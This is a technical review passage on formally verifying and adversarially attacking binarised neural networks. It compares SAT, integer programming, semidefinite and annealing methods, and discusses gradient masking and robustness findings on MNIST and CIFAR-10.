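The first change is to how weights are set to zero, which removes inputs from a neuron's count. The usual method zeroes every weight below a threshold, but this leaves the convolutional layers with few zeros. In a small MNIST network, it zeroed 84% of the weights in the large fully connected layer but only 16% in the first layer. BinMask instead trains a separate on-off switch for each weight, which raised the first layer's share to 91%. The mean solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 97.59% to 97.35%.

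Larger networks also needed a penalty on the neurons' thresholds. A neuron can be written as a test of whether at most b of n statements are true. If b is close to n/2, the solver may have to fix about half of the inputs before the neuron's output is determined. If b is 3, four true statements are enough to determine it. The training program therefore adds a penalty proportional to max(b − 5, 0) for each neuron.

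On the large MNIST network, the strongest penalty cut the average b from 148 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. On CIFAR-10, the time fell from 206 seconds to 0.009, but accuracy fell much further, from 53.91% to 35.17%.

With both changes, the method works on much larger networks than those in the integer programming studies. The large MNIST network has about 48,000 hidden neurons across four convolutional layers and two fully connected hidden layers, compared with at most 1,100 in Kim and Luedtke's experiments. Checking one image took about 0.12 seconds, nearly all of it spent building the formula, and no search reached the two-minute limit.

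Jia and Rinard report a speed-up of 338 to 2,441 times over exact verification of real-valued networks with the same architecture, using times from an earlier paper. This speed-up doesn't measure how SAT compares with MILP on the same BNN.

Rounding the pixels also makes the search easier. A SAT solver needs true-or-false variables, so a pixel that can take 51 grey levels requires 50 of them. The networks avoid this by first rounding every pixel to a multiple of a fixed step, which for MNIST is 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.3, each pixel then has at most two possible values. A fully black pixel has only one, because 0.3 still rounds to 0, and most pixels in an MNIST image are black. The rounding is part of the network, so the proofs are valid, but the solver searches a much smaller space than a budget of 0.3 would otherwise allow. A network that took all 256 grey levels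 as input would be harder to check.

### Proofs that another program can check

If a solver reports an input that makes the network fail, we can check it by running the network, but this can't check a claim that no such input exists, so a bug in the solver could go unnoticed. SAT solvers can address this by writing a certificate that lists the clauses they derived, ending in a contradiction. A separate and much simpler program then checks that each clause follows from earlier ones.

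MiniSatCS can't do this, because the standard certificate formats have no way to record a deduction from a counting constraint. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) added one. The first clause that the solver learned in the five-input example, h₁ ∨ x₁, shows how it works. The certificate would first list some simple clauses, each of which follows from a single counting constraint:

- x₁ ∨ x₂, x₁ ∨ x₃ and x₁ ∨ x₅, because the budget allows only one flip
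- h₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₅, because three true inputs turn neuron 1 on

To check h₁ ∨ x₁, the checker assumes that h₁ and x₁ are both false. The first three clauses then make x₂, x₃ and x₅ true, which violates the fourth. So h₁ and x₁ can't both be false, and the checker accepts the clause.

The checker comes with a formal proof that its machine code is correct, so nobody has to trust the solver. But the certificate covers only the formula. If the script that wrote the formula reversed a comparison or rounded a threshold the wrong way, the checker would still accept the certificate, and the result would apply to a different network from the one being tested.

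Yang and colleagues tested the system on 125 searches for which no failure exists, with a limit of 500 seconds for each tool:

| Solver and checker | Solved | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| with built-in counting (CryptoMiniSat-BNN) | 125 | 124 |
| with counts written as clauses (CaDiCaL) | 77 | 77 |
| with linear inequalities (RoundingSat) | 123 | 67 |

RoundingSat solved nearly everything, but its checker often ran out of time. The new solver was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS when neither produced certificates.

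The certificates exposed a bug in the solver before the experiments were finished. When a neuron's output is false, the solver reverses the sense of the neuron's inputs, but the code failed to update the records that track them, so the solver drew false conclusions. Yang and colleagues noticed the bug only when they ran benchmarks through the certification system, and they say ordinary testing would have had trouble finding it.

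This is probably the clearest advantage of SAT over integer programming here, because Gurobi doesn't produce a proof of this kind when it reports that no failure exists.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Another option is a tighter relaxation. A semidefinite relaxation still allows half-active neurons, but it adds variables for the products of pairs of outputs and requires those products to be consistent with one another.

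Take three outputs s₁, s₂ and s₃. If their products could be any numbers from −1 to +1, then s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ could be as low as −3, which would mean that every pair disagrees. That is impossible for three values of ±1. The semidefinite relaxation uses the fact that squares can't be negative:

(s₁ + s₂ + s₃)² = 3 + 2(s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃) ≥ 0.

So the sum of the products is at least −1.5, much closer to the true minimum of −1. The relaxation imposes every inequality of this type, one for each way of weighting the outputs.

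*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024), by Yang and colleagues (a different team), applies this method to the encoding with s² = 1 and s·a ≥ 0, where s is a neuron's output and a its pre-activation. To keep the problem manageable, they include only products of variables that belong to the same group. With two hidden layers, for example, each group contains the whole first hidden layer plus one pixel or one second-layer neuron.

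They prove that this basic version can give a worse bound than the linear relaxation, and fix this by adding conditions that always hold for the real network. If w·x is a neuron's weighted sum before the bias and n is its number of nonzero weights, w·x must lie between −n and n. Therefore (1 + s)(n − w·x) ≥ 0 and (1 − s)(n + w·x) ≥ 0. These inequalities are redundant for the network itself, but they tighten the relaxation enough that its bound is never worse than the linear one. On a randomly generated network with 300 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the linear bound was −78.8, the basic semidefinite bound −78.6 and the improved one −24.7, where higher is better.

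The next table compares the methods on 100 MNIST images and a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. The ℓ∞ budgets are in grey levels, and the MILP had a time limit of 600 seconds.

| Budget | Proved safe, linear | Proved safe, semidefinite | Proved safe, MILP | Failures, MILP | Mean time, semidefinite (s) | Mean time, MILP (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 | 3 | 12.0 | 2.2 |
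| 0.5 | 0 | 23 | 63 | 9 | 42.4 | 220.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 139.2 | 455.6 |

The semidefinite relaxation is far stronger than the linear one, but the MILP still proved more images safe at every budget except under ℓ2 budgets, and it also found failures. The relaxation was faster at the larger budgets. It did better under ℓ2 budgets. At the largest ℓ2 budget for this network, the relaxation proved 27 images safe in 63 seconds on average, while the MILP proved 23 safe, found 4 failures and averaged 476 seconds.

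Yang and colleagues also tried a much larger network on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, hidden layers of 5,000 and 800 neurons, and 47.66% accuracy. They gave each method an hour per image. Of the first 40 test images, the network classified 22 correctly, and the results for those were:

- The MILP found failures for 12 images, eight of them in under a second. The relaxation can't find failures, so it reached no conclusion on any of these.
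- The relaxation proved four images safe, in 6 to 20 minutes each. The MILP proved one of the four safe in 9 seconds and timed out on the other three.
- Neither method settled the remaining six.

The two methods therefore complement each other, and it would be sensible to run the MILP for a minute or two, which would have caught all 12 failures, and then try the relaxation on the remaining images. The MILP was a plain one, without Kim and Luedtke's methods for fixing neurons, which might have settled some of the images on which it timed out.

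The budget was also only 0.2/255 on pixels scaled from −1 to +1, which is a tenth of a grey level. The only 8-bit image within that budget is the reference image itself. The failures are real for a network that accepts continuous inputs, but rounding those inputs to whole grey levels would undo every failure.

Yang and colleagues suggest using semidefinite bounds inside branch and bound, but these bounds are slow to compute. In the MNIST tests, a linear bound took under 0.1 seconds, while a semidefinite one took from a few seconds to over two minutes. Kim and Luedtke's plain integer program needed an average of more than 9,000 subproblems per search, and the tighter bounds would have to eliminate nearly all of those to save time overall.

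### Turning the constraints into penalties

Annealers are machines or programs that search for low values of a quadratic function of binary variables. They start with a lot of randomness, which helps them escape poor solutions, and gradually reduce it. Many accept only problems without constraints, known as QUBO (quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation) problems. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) showed how to write the search for failures as a QUBO problem.

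The trick is to replace each constraint with a penalty that is zero when the constraint holds. Take a neuron with three inputs, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be 1 for each input that matches its weight. The number of matches, from 0 to 3, can be written as a two-digit binary number, 2y + a. The first digit, y, is 1 exactly when at least two inputs match, so it is the neuron's output. The penalty is

(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ − 2y − a)².

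With two matches, y = 1 and a = 0 give a penalty of zero, while y = 0 gives at least 1. The same method works for 7, 15 or 31 inputs, with more digits, so Singh and colleagues pad a 784-pixel image to 1,023 values. The full objective is the number of flipped pixels plus all the penalties, including one for failing to change the prediction.

Singh and colleagues give every penalty a weight of 1, so breaking a constraint can add no more to the function than flipping one pixel. If the nearest failure takes ten flips, leaving the image unchanged and incurring the penalty for a correct prediction could add 1 instead of 10, and the lowest point of the function would not be a failure. A weight larger than the flip budget would prevent this. Singh and colleagues report that the lowest-energy solutions in their tests did satisfy all the constraints, and they leave other weights for future work.

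Each test network had only seven hidden neurons and ten outputs, and accuracy ranged from 41% to 66%. The search could flip many pixels, up to 128 of 256 selected ones for full-size images. At that size, the QUBO had 2,235 variables and represented about a million constraints. A program called the free energy machine satisfied all the constraints at all four image sizes, and running the networks on its solutions confirmed that they caused failures. Simulated annealing satisfied all the constraints at the two smallest sizes and violated one or two at the others. Gurobi violated between two and eight.

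Gurobi was solving the QUBO and not the direct MILP, so this result does not show that annealing beats integer programming. Converting constraints to penalties removes information that a MILP solver uses to fix variables and discard parts of the search. Singh and colleagues also ended Gurobi's runs early when it stopped making progress. For a given wrong class, a direct integer program for the largest of these networks would need only 256 binary variables for the pixels and seven for the hidden neurons. The seven neurons have only 128 combinations of outputs, so a direct search should be easy.

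The same problem affects the hardware results. On a two-class network with 113 QUBO variables, Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a conventional chip designed for such problems, found a valid solution in 0.37 seconds. Simulated annealing took 3.6 seconds, and Gurobi took 61 seconds on the QUBO. D-Wave's quantum annealer satisfied only 356 of the 1,273 constraints. Each of its qubits connects to only a few others, while the squared penalties link every pair of variables within a constraint, so even a small network is hard to fit onto the machine.

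### Using imperfect solutions

An annealer's solution can be useful even if it violates some constraints, because only the list of pixels to flip is needed and a forward pass can recalculate everything else. Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) use this in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*. They take whatever state the annealer ends in, apply its flips to the image and run the BNN. If the prediction is wrong and the flips are within the budget, they have found a failure, even if the annealer's values for the hidden neurons were inconsistent.

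Their annealer does its arithmetic inside the memory that stores the QUBO's coefficients, which avoids moving them back and forth. It goes through the variables in order, calculates how flipping each one would change the objective, and flips it if the objective would fall. On its own, this procedure would get stuck at the first state that no single flip improves.

The randomness comes from memory errors. At a low supply voltage, reading a memory cell sometimes corrupts the stored bit, so the annealer works with slightly wrong coefficients and makes some flips it otherwise wouldn't. The voltage then rises, and the errors become rarer. The design protects the sign of each coefficient from these errors and periodically restores the correct values.

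The design has about 9.1 megabits of memory. At 8 bits per coefficient, it can hold a full matrix for just over 1,000 variables, less than half the 2,235 that Singh and colleagues needed for full-size images and seven hidden neurons. Vadlamani and colleagues project that the design would converge 178 times faster than a conventional processor and be 1,538 times more power-efficient. They measured the memory's error rates on a real chip, but the annealing results come from simulations.

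Replaying the flips prevents a badly weighted penalty or a noisy coefficient from producing a false failure, so at worst either one wastes a run. But an annealer, like IProp, computes no bound, so it can't verify an input.

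## What the failures say about brittleness in quantised models

Replaying an input can prove that a particular network gets it wrong, but it can't show whether binarised networks are more brittle than ordinary ones. The earliest experiments suggested that they were less brittle, but much of that apparent robustness came from attacks that missed nearby failures.

### The first measurements

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) trained three kinds of convolutional network on MNIST: full-precision, binarised, and binarised with a small learned scaling factor in the hidden layers. They attacked each with a single step of FGSM and with a transferred attack, in which they trained an ordinary network to imitate the target, attacked the imitation, and gave the resulting images to the target. The table shows the percentage of images that the largest networks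 classified correctly.

| Network | Clean images | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Transferred, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full precision | 98.9 | 74 | 17 | 73 |
| binarised | 97.7 | 89 | 78 | 39 |
| binarised, with scaling | 98.8 | 73 | 16 | 54 |

FGSM must have missed many of the plain binarised network's failures. The network looks far more robust than the full-precision one under FGSM, but the transferred attack cut its accuracy to 39% without using the network's own weights. The scaling factor's effect is also suspicious, because it made the network slightly more accurate on clean images but removed its advantage under FGSM.

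A stronger attack that takes many small steps gave similar results. After 100 steps, nearly every full-precision network had an accuracy of zero, while the largest plain binarised network still had 22%. Galloway and colleagues concluded that binarisation helps against some attacks, but suspected that part of the apparent benefit was not real.

### Gradient masking

They suspected gradient masking, which means that failures exist nearby but the gradient doesn't help an attack find them. In a BNN, one possible cause is the surrogate gradient, which is zero whenever a pre-activation is outside the range −1 to +1.

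In the five-input network, the surrogate's usefulness depends on the reference input. At (+, +, +, +, +), the pre-activations are 5, 1 and 1, so only neurons 2 and 3 pass a gradient back. That gradient points towards lowering inputs 1 and 3, and flipping either one causes a failure. At (+, +, +, −, +), all three pre-activations are 3, so the surrogate gradient is zero for every input and gives the attack no direction, although seven of the ten possible pairs of flips make the network fail.

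The surrogate can also give a misleading direction. Khalil and colleagues varied one input of a BNN with three hidden layers of 30 neurons and two output classes, and plotted the true scores beside the surrogate's. The two plots differ so much that the surrogate is a poor guide to which class's score rises as the input changes. This is one input of one small network, but their exact searches on other small networks support the same conclusion, since FGSM's margins were often far below the maximum.

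The other cause is the size of the scores. In the networks with 64 first-layer filters, Galloway and colleagues found that the plain binarised version's scores were about four times larger than those of the other two versions. Attacks usually follow the gradient of a loss, which the program computes by first turning the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes and scores sₐ and s_b, the probability of class A is

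1/(1 + e^−(sₐ − s_b)).

If the correct class leads by 40, its probability differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The gradient is proportional to that difference, so it is tiny, and rounding can turn parts of it into exactly zero. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can work with tiny values but not with zeros, which have no sign.

### Repairing the gradient

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number before the softmax fixes this without changing any prediction, because the scores stay in the same order. Dividing by 20 reduces the lead from 40 to 2, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.88.

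*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) used this idea to strengthen PGD, the repeated form of FGSM. If the scaling factor is too small, the gradient fades again, so the paper tested two ways of choosing it. One is based on how strongly, on average, changes in the input affect the network's scores. The other searches for the factor that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the input.

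They tested two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of eight grey levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column uses the first way of choosing the factor.

| Network | Clean images | PGD | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.2 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.7 | 8.6 | 0.03 |
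| VGG-16, full precision | 93.3 | 0.04 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.5 | 47.3 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.7 | 78.0 | 0.01 |

With ordinary PGD, the fully binarised VGG-16 seems to withstand most attacks. With rescaled scores, it withstands almost none.

Gupta and Ajanthan also found signs of masking that don't depend on their own attack. Running PGD for more steps on a binarised ResNet-18 didn't make it stronger, and attacks transferred from a full-precision network worked better than direct ones. An attack that uses no gradients cut the fully binarised VGG-16's accuracy to 16.7%, while PGD cut it only to 78.0%. One standard check found no sign of masking, because PGD succeeded more often with a larger budget. They attribute this to the attack's random first step.

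At this budget, the faded gradient seems to have mattered more than the surrogate's wrong directions. The networks with only binary weights also looked robust, even though they have ordinary activations and so can be attacked without a surrogate. Rescaling was enough to break the fully binarised networks, and it doesn't change the surrogate's slope inside the network. Failures are probably so common within eight grey levels that a rough direction is enough to find one.

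Masking also affects the comparison between gradient attacks and integer programming. IProp beat FGSM in its original tests, but on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, Gupta and Ajanthan's rescaled attack changed more predictions than IProp at every budget they tried. IProp's lead over FGSM was therefore partly due to FGSM being a weak attack.

Not every binarised network has the problem. For ImageNet, developers usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add scaling factors to the layers in between. Gupta and Ajanthan found that ordinary attacks succeeded completely on such networks, which fits what Galloway and colleagues found when they added a scaling factor.

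### Exact accuracy beside accuracy under attack

A network's robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that it classifies correctly and for which no failure exists within the budget. An attack can only overestimate this number, because any image for which it finds no failure is counted as safe. An exact solver gives the true value if it settles every search.

Jia and Rinard measured both for convolutional BNNs that they had trained to resist attacks. They set the results beside figures from an earlier paper for real-valued networks with the same architecture. These are the percentages for the smaller architecture:

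| Task and ℓ∞ budget | BNN: clean | BNN: PGD | BNN: exact | Real-valued: clean | Real-valued: PGD | Real-valued: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.4 | 93.5 | 89.3 | 98.7 | 95.1 | 94.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.3 | 80.7 | 66.4 | 97.3 | 92.1 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 26.1 | 61.1 | 49.9 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.8 | 24.6 | 18.9 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 20.3 |

PGD overestimates robustness for the real-valued networks too, so a gap between the two measures doesn't prove masking by binarisation. The gap is clearly wider for the BNN at the smaller budget on each dataset, but similar for both kinds of network at the larger budgets.

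PGD can greatly overestimate robustness when the budget is larger than the one used in training. Jia and Rinard took the small MNIST network they had trained at a budget of 0.1 and tested it at 0.3. Its accuracy under PGD was 70.7%, but its exact robust accuracy was 25.5%. For about 45% of the test images, 100 steps of PGD missed a failure that existed.

PGD can also rank two networks in the wrong order. At a test budget of 0.1, the small MNIST network trained at 0.1 had higher accuracy under PGD than the one trained at 0.3 (93.5% against 91.7%), but lower exact robust accuracy (89.3% against 90.2%).

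### Do BNNs have failures close to ordinary inputs?

Three easily confused claims about BNNs need very different evidence: that they have failures close to ordinary inputs, that they have more of these failures than equally accurate full-precision networks, and that binarisation is the reason.

Finding nearby failures and replaying them is enough to show that they exist. Gupta and Ajanthan's attack did this for almost every CIFAR-10 test image within eight grey levels. Jia and Rinard's exact searches found the same within two grey levels. They trained a small CIFAR-10 BNN without any defence, which reached 55% accuracy, and checked 40 random test images. The network was not both correct and safe on any of them. On MNIST, a similar BNN was correct and safe on 52% of 40 images at a budget of 0.1, so nearby failures are common there but far from universal.

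This claim is therefore well supported for undefended networks. It doesn't set BNNs apart, because ordinary PGD also reduced the full-precision networks' accuracy to nearly zero.

### Do they have more than full-precision networks?

A fair comparison needs both kinds of network to have the same architecture, similar clean accuracy and equally careful training, and the search must be equally effective on each. The perturbation budget must also be small enough to show a difference. At eight grey levels, the undefended networks all have a robust accuracy of about zero, so results at that budget can't be used to determine which kind is more robust.

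Training the networks to resist attacks avoids this floor. Gupta and Ajanthan trained several versions of ResNet-18 this way and then applied their rescaled attack. The full-precision network kept 47.2% accuracy, while three versions with binary weights kept between 39.4% and 42.1%. Part of the gap may reflect lower accuracy on clean images, which binarisation commonly causes. These networks had ordinary activations, so the result doesn't apply directly to fully binarised networks.

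In Jia and Rinard's exact results, the BNN is less robust than the real-valued network in all four rows, but it is also less accurate on clean images. Clean accuracy is closest on MNIST at 0.1, where 92% of the correctly classified images are safe for the BNN and 96% for the real-valued network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy differs by less than three points, and almost exactly half of the correctly classified images are safe for each network. On MNIST at 0.3, clean accuracy also differs by only three points, but the safe share is 70% for the BNN and 83% for the real-valued network.

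Lazarus and Kochenderfer report a larger difference. At a budget of 0.3, they verified 61.8% of MNIST images for their BNN and 80.7% for a full-precision network. However, the mean times, share of timeouts and verified accuracy they report for the full-precision network match, to the last digit, those that Jia and Rinard took from the earlier paper. If these are the same results, the difference would reflect training more than precision, because the full-precision network was trained for robustness, while Lazarus and Kochenderfer describe their own training setup as very simple.

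Network size also matters. Galloway and colleagues trained full-precision networks and scaled binarised ones with PGD, then attacked both using FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.3. With 64 first-layer filters, the binarised network kept 67% accuracy and the full-precision network kept 80%. With 256 filters, the figures were 86% and 85%. FGSM is a weak test, but the results suggest that a binarised network may need more neurons to learn the same robust behaviour.

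Overall, BNNs seem somewhat less robust than full-precision networks of the same architecture, but there is no convincing evidence of a large difference when clean accuracy is equal.

### Is binarisation the cause?

Answering this requires changing only the precision. Rehman and Shafique (2026) come close to this for 8-bit networks in *AERIAL*. Their networks read brain signals and determine which of four movements a person is imagining. They compared 32-bit networks with two kinds of 8-bit version, one made by rounding a finished network and the other by continuing training with the rounding included. They repeated each experiment for nine people and three random starting points.

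For one architecture, clean accuracy was 57.4% at 32 bits and 57.4% and 57.5% for the two 8-bit versions. Under PGD attack, it fell to 22.8%, 22.6% and 22.5% respectively. Rehman and Shafique checked for gradient masking by transferring attacks between the 32-bit and 8-bit networks. The transferred attacks were almost as effective as direct ones, so the 8-bit gradients were still informative. Rounding to 8 bits had practically no effect on robustness here.

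Other recent results at low precision point in different directions, partly because they measure different things:

- *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites work by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones. It cautions that they only reused attacks designed for ordinary networks.
- *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) covers attacks that change one patch of an image. Against CIFAR-10 networks with a special defence, the success rate rose steadily from 24.8% at 32 bits to 26.5% at 8 bits, 29.5% at 4 bits and 31.3% at 2 bits.
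- *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) measures tolerance of random noise. Some networks tolerated more noise at 8 bits than at 4, while another tolerated slightly less.
- *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) gives an example in which a small change to a coding prompt made language models fail while their quantised versions still answered correctly. Its explanation, that quantisation makes a model rely on more robust features, is an interpretation.

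Results for 8-bit networks may also be a poor guide to one-bit networks. Rounding a number to one of 256 levels changes it slightly, whereas the sign function keeps only which side of a threshold the number is on.

### Changing only the input encoding

A threshold can help robustness by erasing any change that doesn't cross it, but it can also hurt robustness by turning a tiny change that does cross it into a large one. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in a different kind of binary classifier in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*.

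A weightless network classifies an image using lookup tables instead of weighted sums. It turns the image into bits, divides the bits into groups, and looks each group up in tables of the patterns that occurred in training. Each digit has its own set of tables, and the network picks the digit whose tables contain the most groups. To turn a pixel into b bits, the network compares it with b evenly spaced thresholds. With one bit the threshold is 0.5, and with six bits the thresholds are 1/7, 2/7 and so on.

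Coutinho and colleagues changed only the number of bits per pixel. They then attacked 200 MNIST images with simulated annealing, which moved one pixel at a time across a neighbouring threshold, within an ℓ2 budget of 3:

| Bits per pixel | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 75.5 |
| 4 | 90.0 |
| 6 | 95.0 |

The distance a pixel must move to cross a threshold can explain the trend. With one bit, a black pixel must rise to 0.5, but with six bits it reaches the first threshold at 1/7. An ℓ2 budget of 3 is therefore enough to push 36 black pixels across the threshold with one bit, and 441 across the first threshold with six. Lower accuracy can't explain the trend, because clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%.

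The position of the thresholds can matter more than their number. Another weightless network uses six bits per pixel but clusters the thresholds where values are common in the training data. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 0.1 cut its accuracy from 95.2% to 10.1%. With six evenly spaced thresholds, the same network was still 94.3% accurate after these pixel changes.

Gradient attacks again made the network look more robust than it was. Coutinho and colleagues trained an ordinary network to imitate the weightless one and attacked the imitation with PGD. With one bit per pixel, only 4% of the images that fooled the imitation also fooled the real network, compared with 31% for six bits. The low one-bit figure is partly due to the ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, which allowed just 2.9% of pixels to change their code. Anyone who tried only this attack would have thought the one-bit network nearly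 immune, but annealing under a different budget fooled it on most images.

This is good evidence that input encoding affects robustness, but weightless networks have no binary weights or sign neurons, so it doesn't show how those affect a BNN. It does complicate the comparison between BNNs and real-valued networks, because Jia and Rinard's BNNs first round every pixel very coarsely, which may account for some of their robustness. The causal claim remains open for BNNs. Testing it would require exact searches on networks that differ only in whether the weights, the activations or the inputs are binary.

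### Weak proofs and weak networks

The largest verified budget is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest failure, and it depends on the solver as well as the network. Kim and Luedtke's extra constraints raised its average by nearly 80% for their largest network, although the network was the same. Any failure an attack finds gives an upper bound, so the true distance lies between the two.

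Timeouts distort comparisons of robust accuracy in the same way. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, Jia and Rinard's larger BNN has an exact robust accuracy of 77.6%. The earlier paper verified 59.6% of images for the real-valued version, but the solver ran out of time on another 24.1%, so that network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 83.7%, above the BNN's.

Networks that barely work cause a different problem, because they can look robust when they have little accuracy left to lose. Rehman and Shafique removed 70% of the weights from one of their 32-bit networks, which reduced its clean accuracy to 26.0%, about what random guessing achieves with four classes. Its accuracy under PGD was 24.0%, the highest of any version of that architecture, but they rightly treat it as a broken network.

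A weak network can also make quantisation look worse than it is. The networks in the annealing experiments were tiny and inaccurate, so it isn't surprising that a search could make them fail. A full-precision network of the same size might fail just as easily, and without one for comparison, we can learn little about binarisation from such failures.

### Images that resemble nothing

Failures don't have to be close to a reference input. In *Network Inversion of Binarised Neural Nets*, Suhail, Chakraborty and Sethi (2024) instead fixed the output and looked for inputs that produce it. They trained a BNN with 20 hidden neurons on MNIST images shrunk to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels, then wrote the network as a logical formula with over 60,000 variables. They required the output to be "2" and generated 100 images with a program that samples varied solutions.

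When Suhail and colleagues ran these images back through the network, it classified all of them as a 2, but several looked nothing like a 2 or anything else in the training data. They call these cases erroneous classifications and warn that such errors could be a serious problem in safety-critical uses.

These failures are a weaker sign of brittleness than a misread digit would be. There are about 10³⁰ black-and-white images of this size, nearly all of them static, and the network has to assign each one to a digit. A full-precision classifier with ten outputs would have to do the same. The network was also only about 75% accurate. The experiment does show that a high score for "2" isn't evidence that the image contains a digit.

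The same method can prove something about every possible input, with no reference input or budget. Suhail and colleagues trained another BNN on 5-by-5 images, and it never predicted "8" for any image they gave it. The solver proved that no input could produce that output, so the network would get every 8 wrong. The cause was inadequate training. The network has only 33.6 million possible inputs, few enough to confirm the result by brute force.

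### Training on the failures

The obvious use for failures is adversarial training, but Khalil and colleagues' full integer program was too slow for it. Gradient attacks are fast enough, but the quality of the training depends on the quality of the failures they find.

Jia and Rinard show how much this matters. They trained their larger CIFAR-10 network in four ways and measured robustness at a budget of 8/255:

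| Failures used in training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Exact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the usual surrogate | 35.4 | 22.8 | 11.1 |
| PGD with a smooth surrogate | 38.8 | 25.0 | 14.7 |
| PGD with an adjustable smooth surrogate | 35.2 | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| the same, plus failures found by the solver | 35.0 | 26.4 | 22.6 |

In the first row, about half of the images that survived PGD had a failure that PGD missed. Training had improved the network's resistance to PGD more than its overall robustness.

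The smooth surrogate has slope 1 − tanh²(r), which becomes small for large pre-activations but never reaches zero. In the five-input network, a pre-activation of 3 gives a slope of about 0.01. At (+, +, +, −, +), where the usual surrogate gave no direction, the gradient is strongest for inputs 1 and 3, and flipping that pair produces the largest possible margin. The adjustable version replaces r with αr and, at the start of each pass through the training data, chooses the α that makes PGD most successful. This version raised exact robust accuracy by more than five points, but accuracy under PGD fell slightly, so testing with PGD alone would have hidden the improvement.

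For the last row, Jia and Rinard used their SAT solver during the final ten passes, on images where PGD had found no failure. This added another 2.5 points while barely reducing clean accuracy. It was feasible because checking a test image took about 0.18 seconds for this network. At that speed, checking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once would take two and a half hours, whereas IProp would take months.

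The solver's speed depends on the penalty that keeps the neurons' thresholds low, and this penalty may also improve robustness. Adding a mild version to the larger CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy under PGD from 15.3% to 27.1%, but lowered clean accuracy from 53.9% to 40.8%. On MNIST, the penalty made little difference to accuracy under PGD. There are no exact robustness figures for the networks without the penalty, because the solver was too slow on them.

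Other attempts at robust training have had mixed results:

- Galloway and colleagues found that timing matters. If attacks start too early, a BNN may not learn to classify clean images, and if they start too late, its weights rarely change sign any more. Training with FGSM lowered the plain binarised network's accuracy under FGSM at 0.3 from 78% to 58%.
- They also tried choosing some of the binary weights at random on every forward pass, so that an attack faces a slightly different network at each step. One such network kept 71% accuracy after 100 steps of the stronger attack, but only 38% after 1,000.
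- Gupta and Ajanthan's rescaled attack worked no better than ordinary PGD for training. Training starts from random weights, when the gradient hasn't yet faded, so there is little for rescaling to repair.
- Suhail and colleagues propose adding an eleventh class for "garbage" and retraining on the meaningless images that their method generates. They haven't tested this.

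## Comparison with testing on random samples

The simplest way to look for failures is to draw inputs at random, run the network on each one and count the wrong predictions. This needs no solver and finds common failures within seconds, even on very large networks, but it can miss rare ones and can't prove that a large region is safe. Unlike an ordinary search by integer programming, it measures how often the network fails.

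### What a clean run shows

Sampling-based testing draws inputs at random from a chosen region under a chosen distribution, such as all images within three bit flips of a reference input, each equally likely. The failure rate p is the probability that a drawn input makes the network fail, so the probability that N independent draws include no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 1%, for example, 300 draws include no failure about 5% of the time.

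The same formula gives an upper limit on p when no draw fails. The 95% limit is the value of p at which N draws would all pass 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 draws without a failure, the limit is 0.03%.

Strict targets therefore require many draws. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion takes about three billion draws, even if none of them fails. They also warn that ordinary confidence limits assume the number of draws is fixed in advance. A tester who watches the results and stops when they look good needs a wider interval.

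Suppose the reference input is an image of 100 black-and-white pixels, and up to three pixels may be flipped. The region contains 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 images. If the network fails on exactly one of them, 10,000 uniform random draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/166,751)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.94. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 500,000 draws.

That is three times the number of images in the region, because random draws repeat images. Testing every image once takes only 166,751 runs and settles the question, but this soon becomes impossible as the region grows. With 784 pixels and ten flips, there are about 2 × 10²² images.

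The assumption that only one image fails is also pessimistic. If flipping one particular pixel makes the network fail whatever the other flips are, 4,951 of the 166,751 images fail (about 3%), and 100 random draws include a failure 95% of the time. In the five-input network, with (+, +, +, −, +) as the reference input and a budget of two flips, seven of the 16 allowed inputs fail, so five draws include a failure 94% of the time.

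### Random changes tend to cancel out

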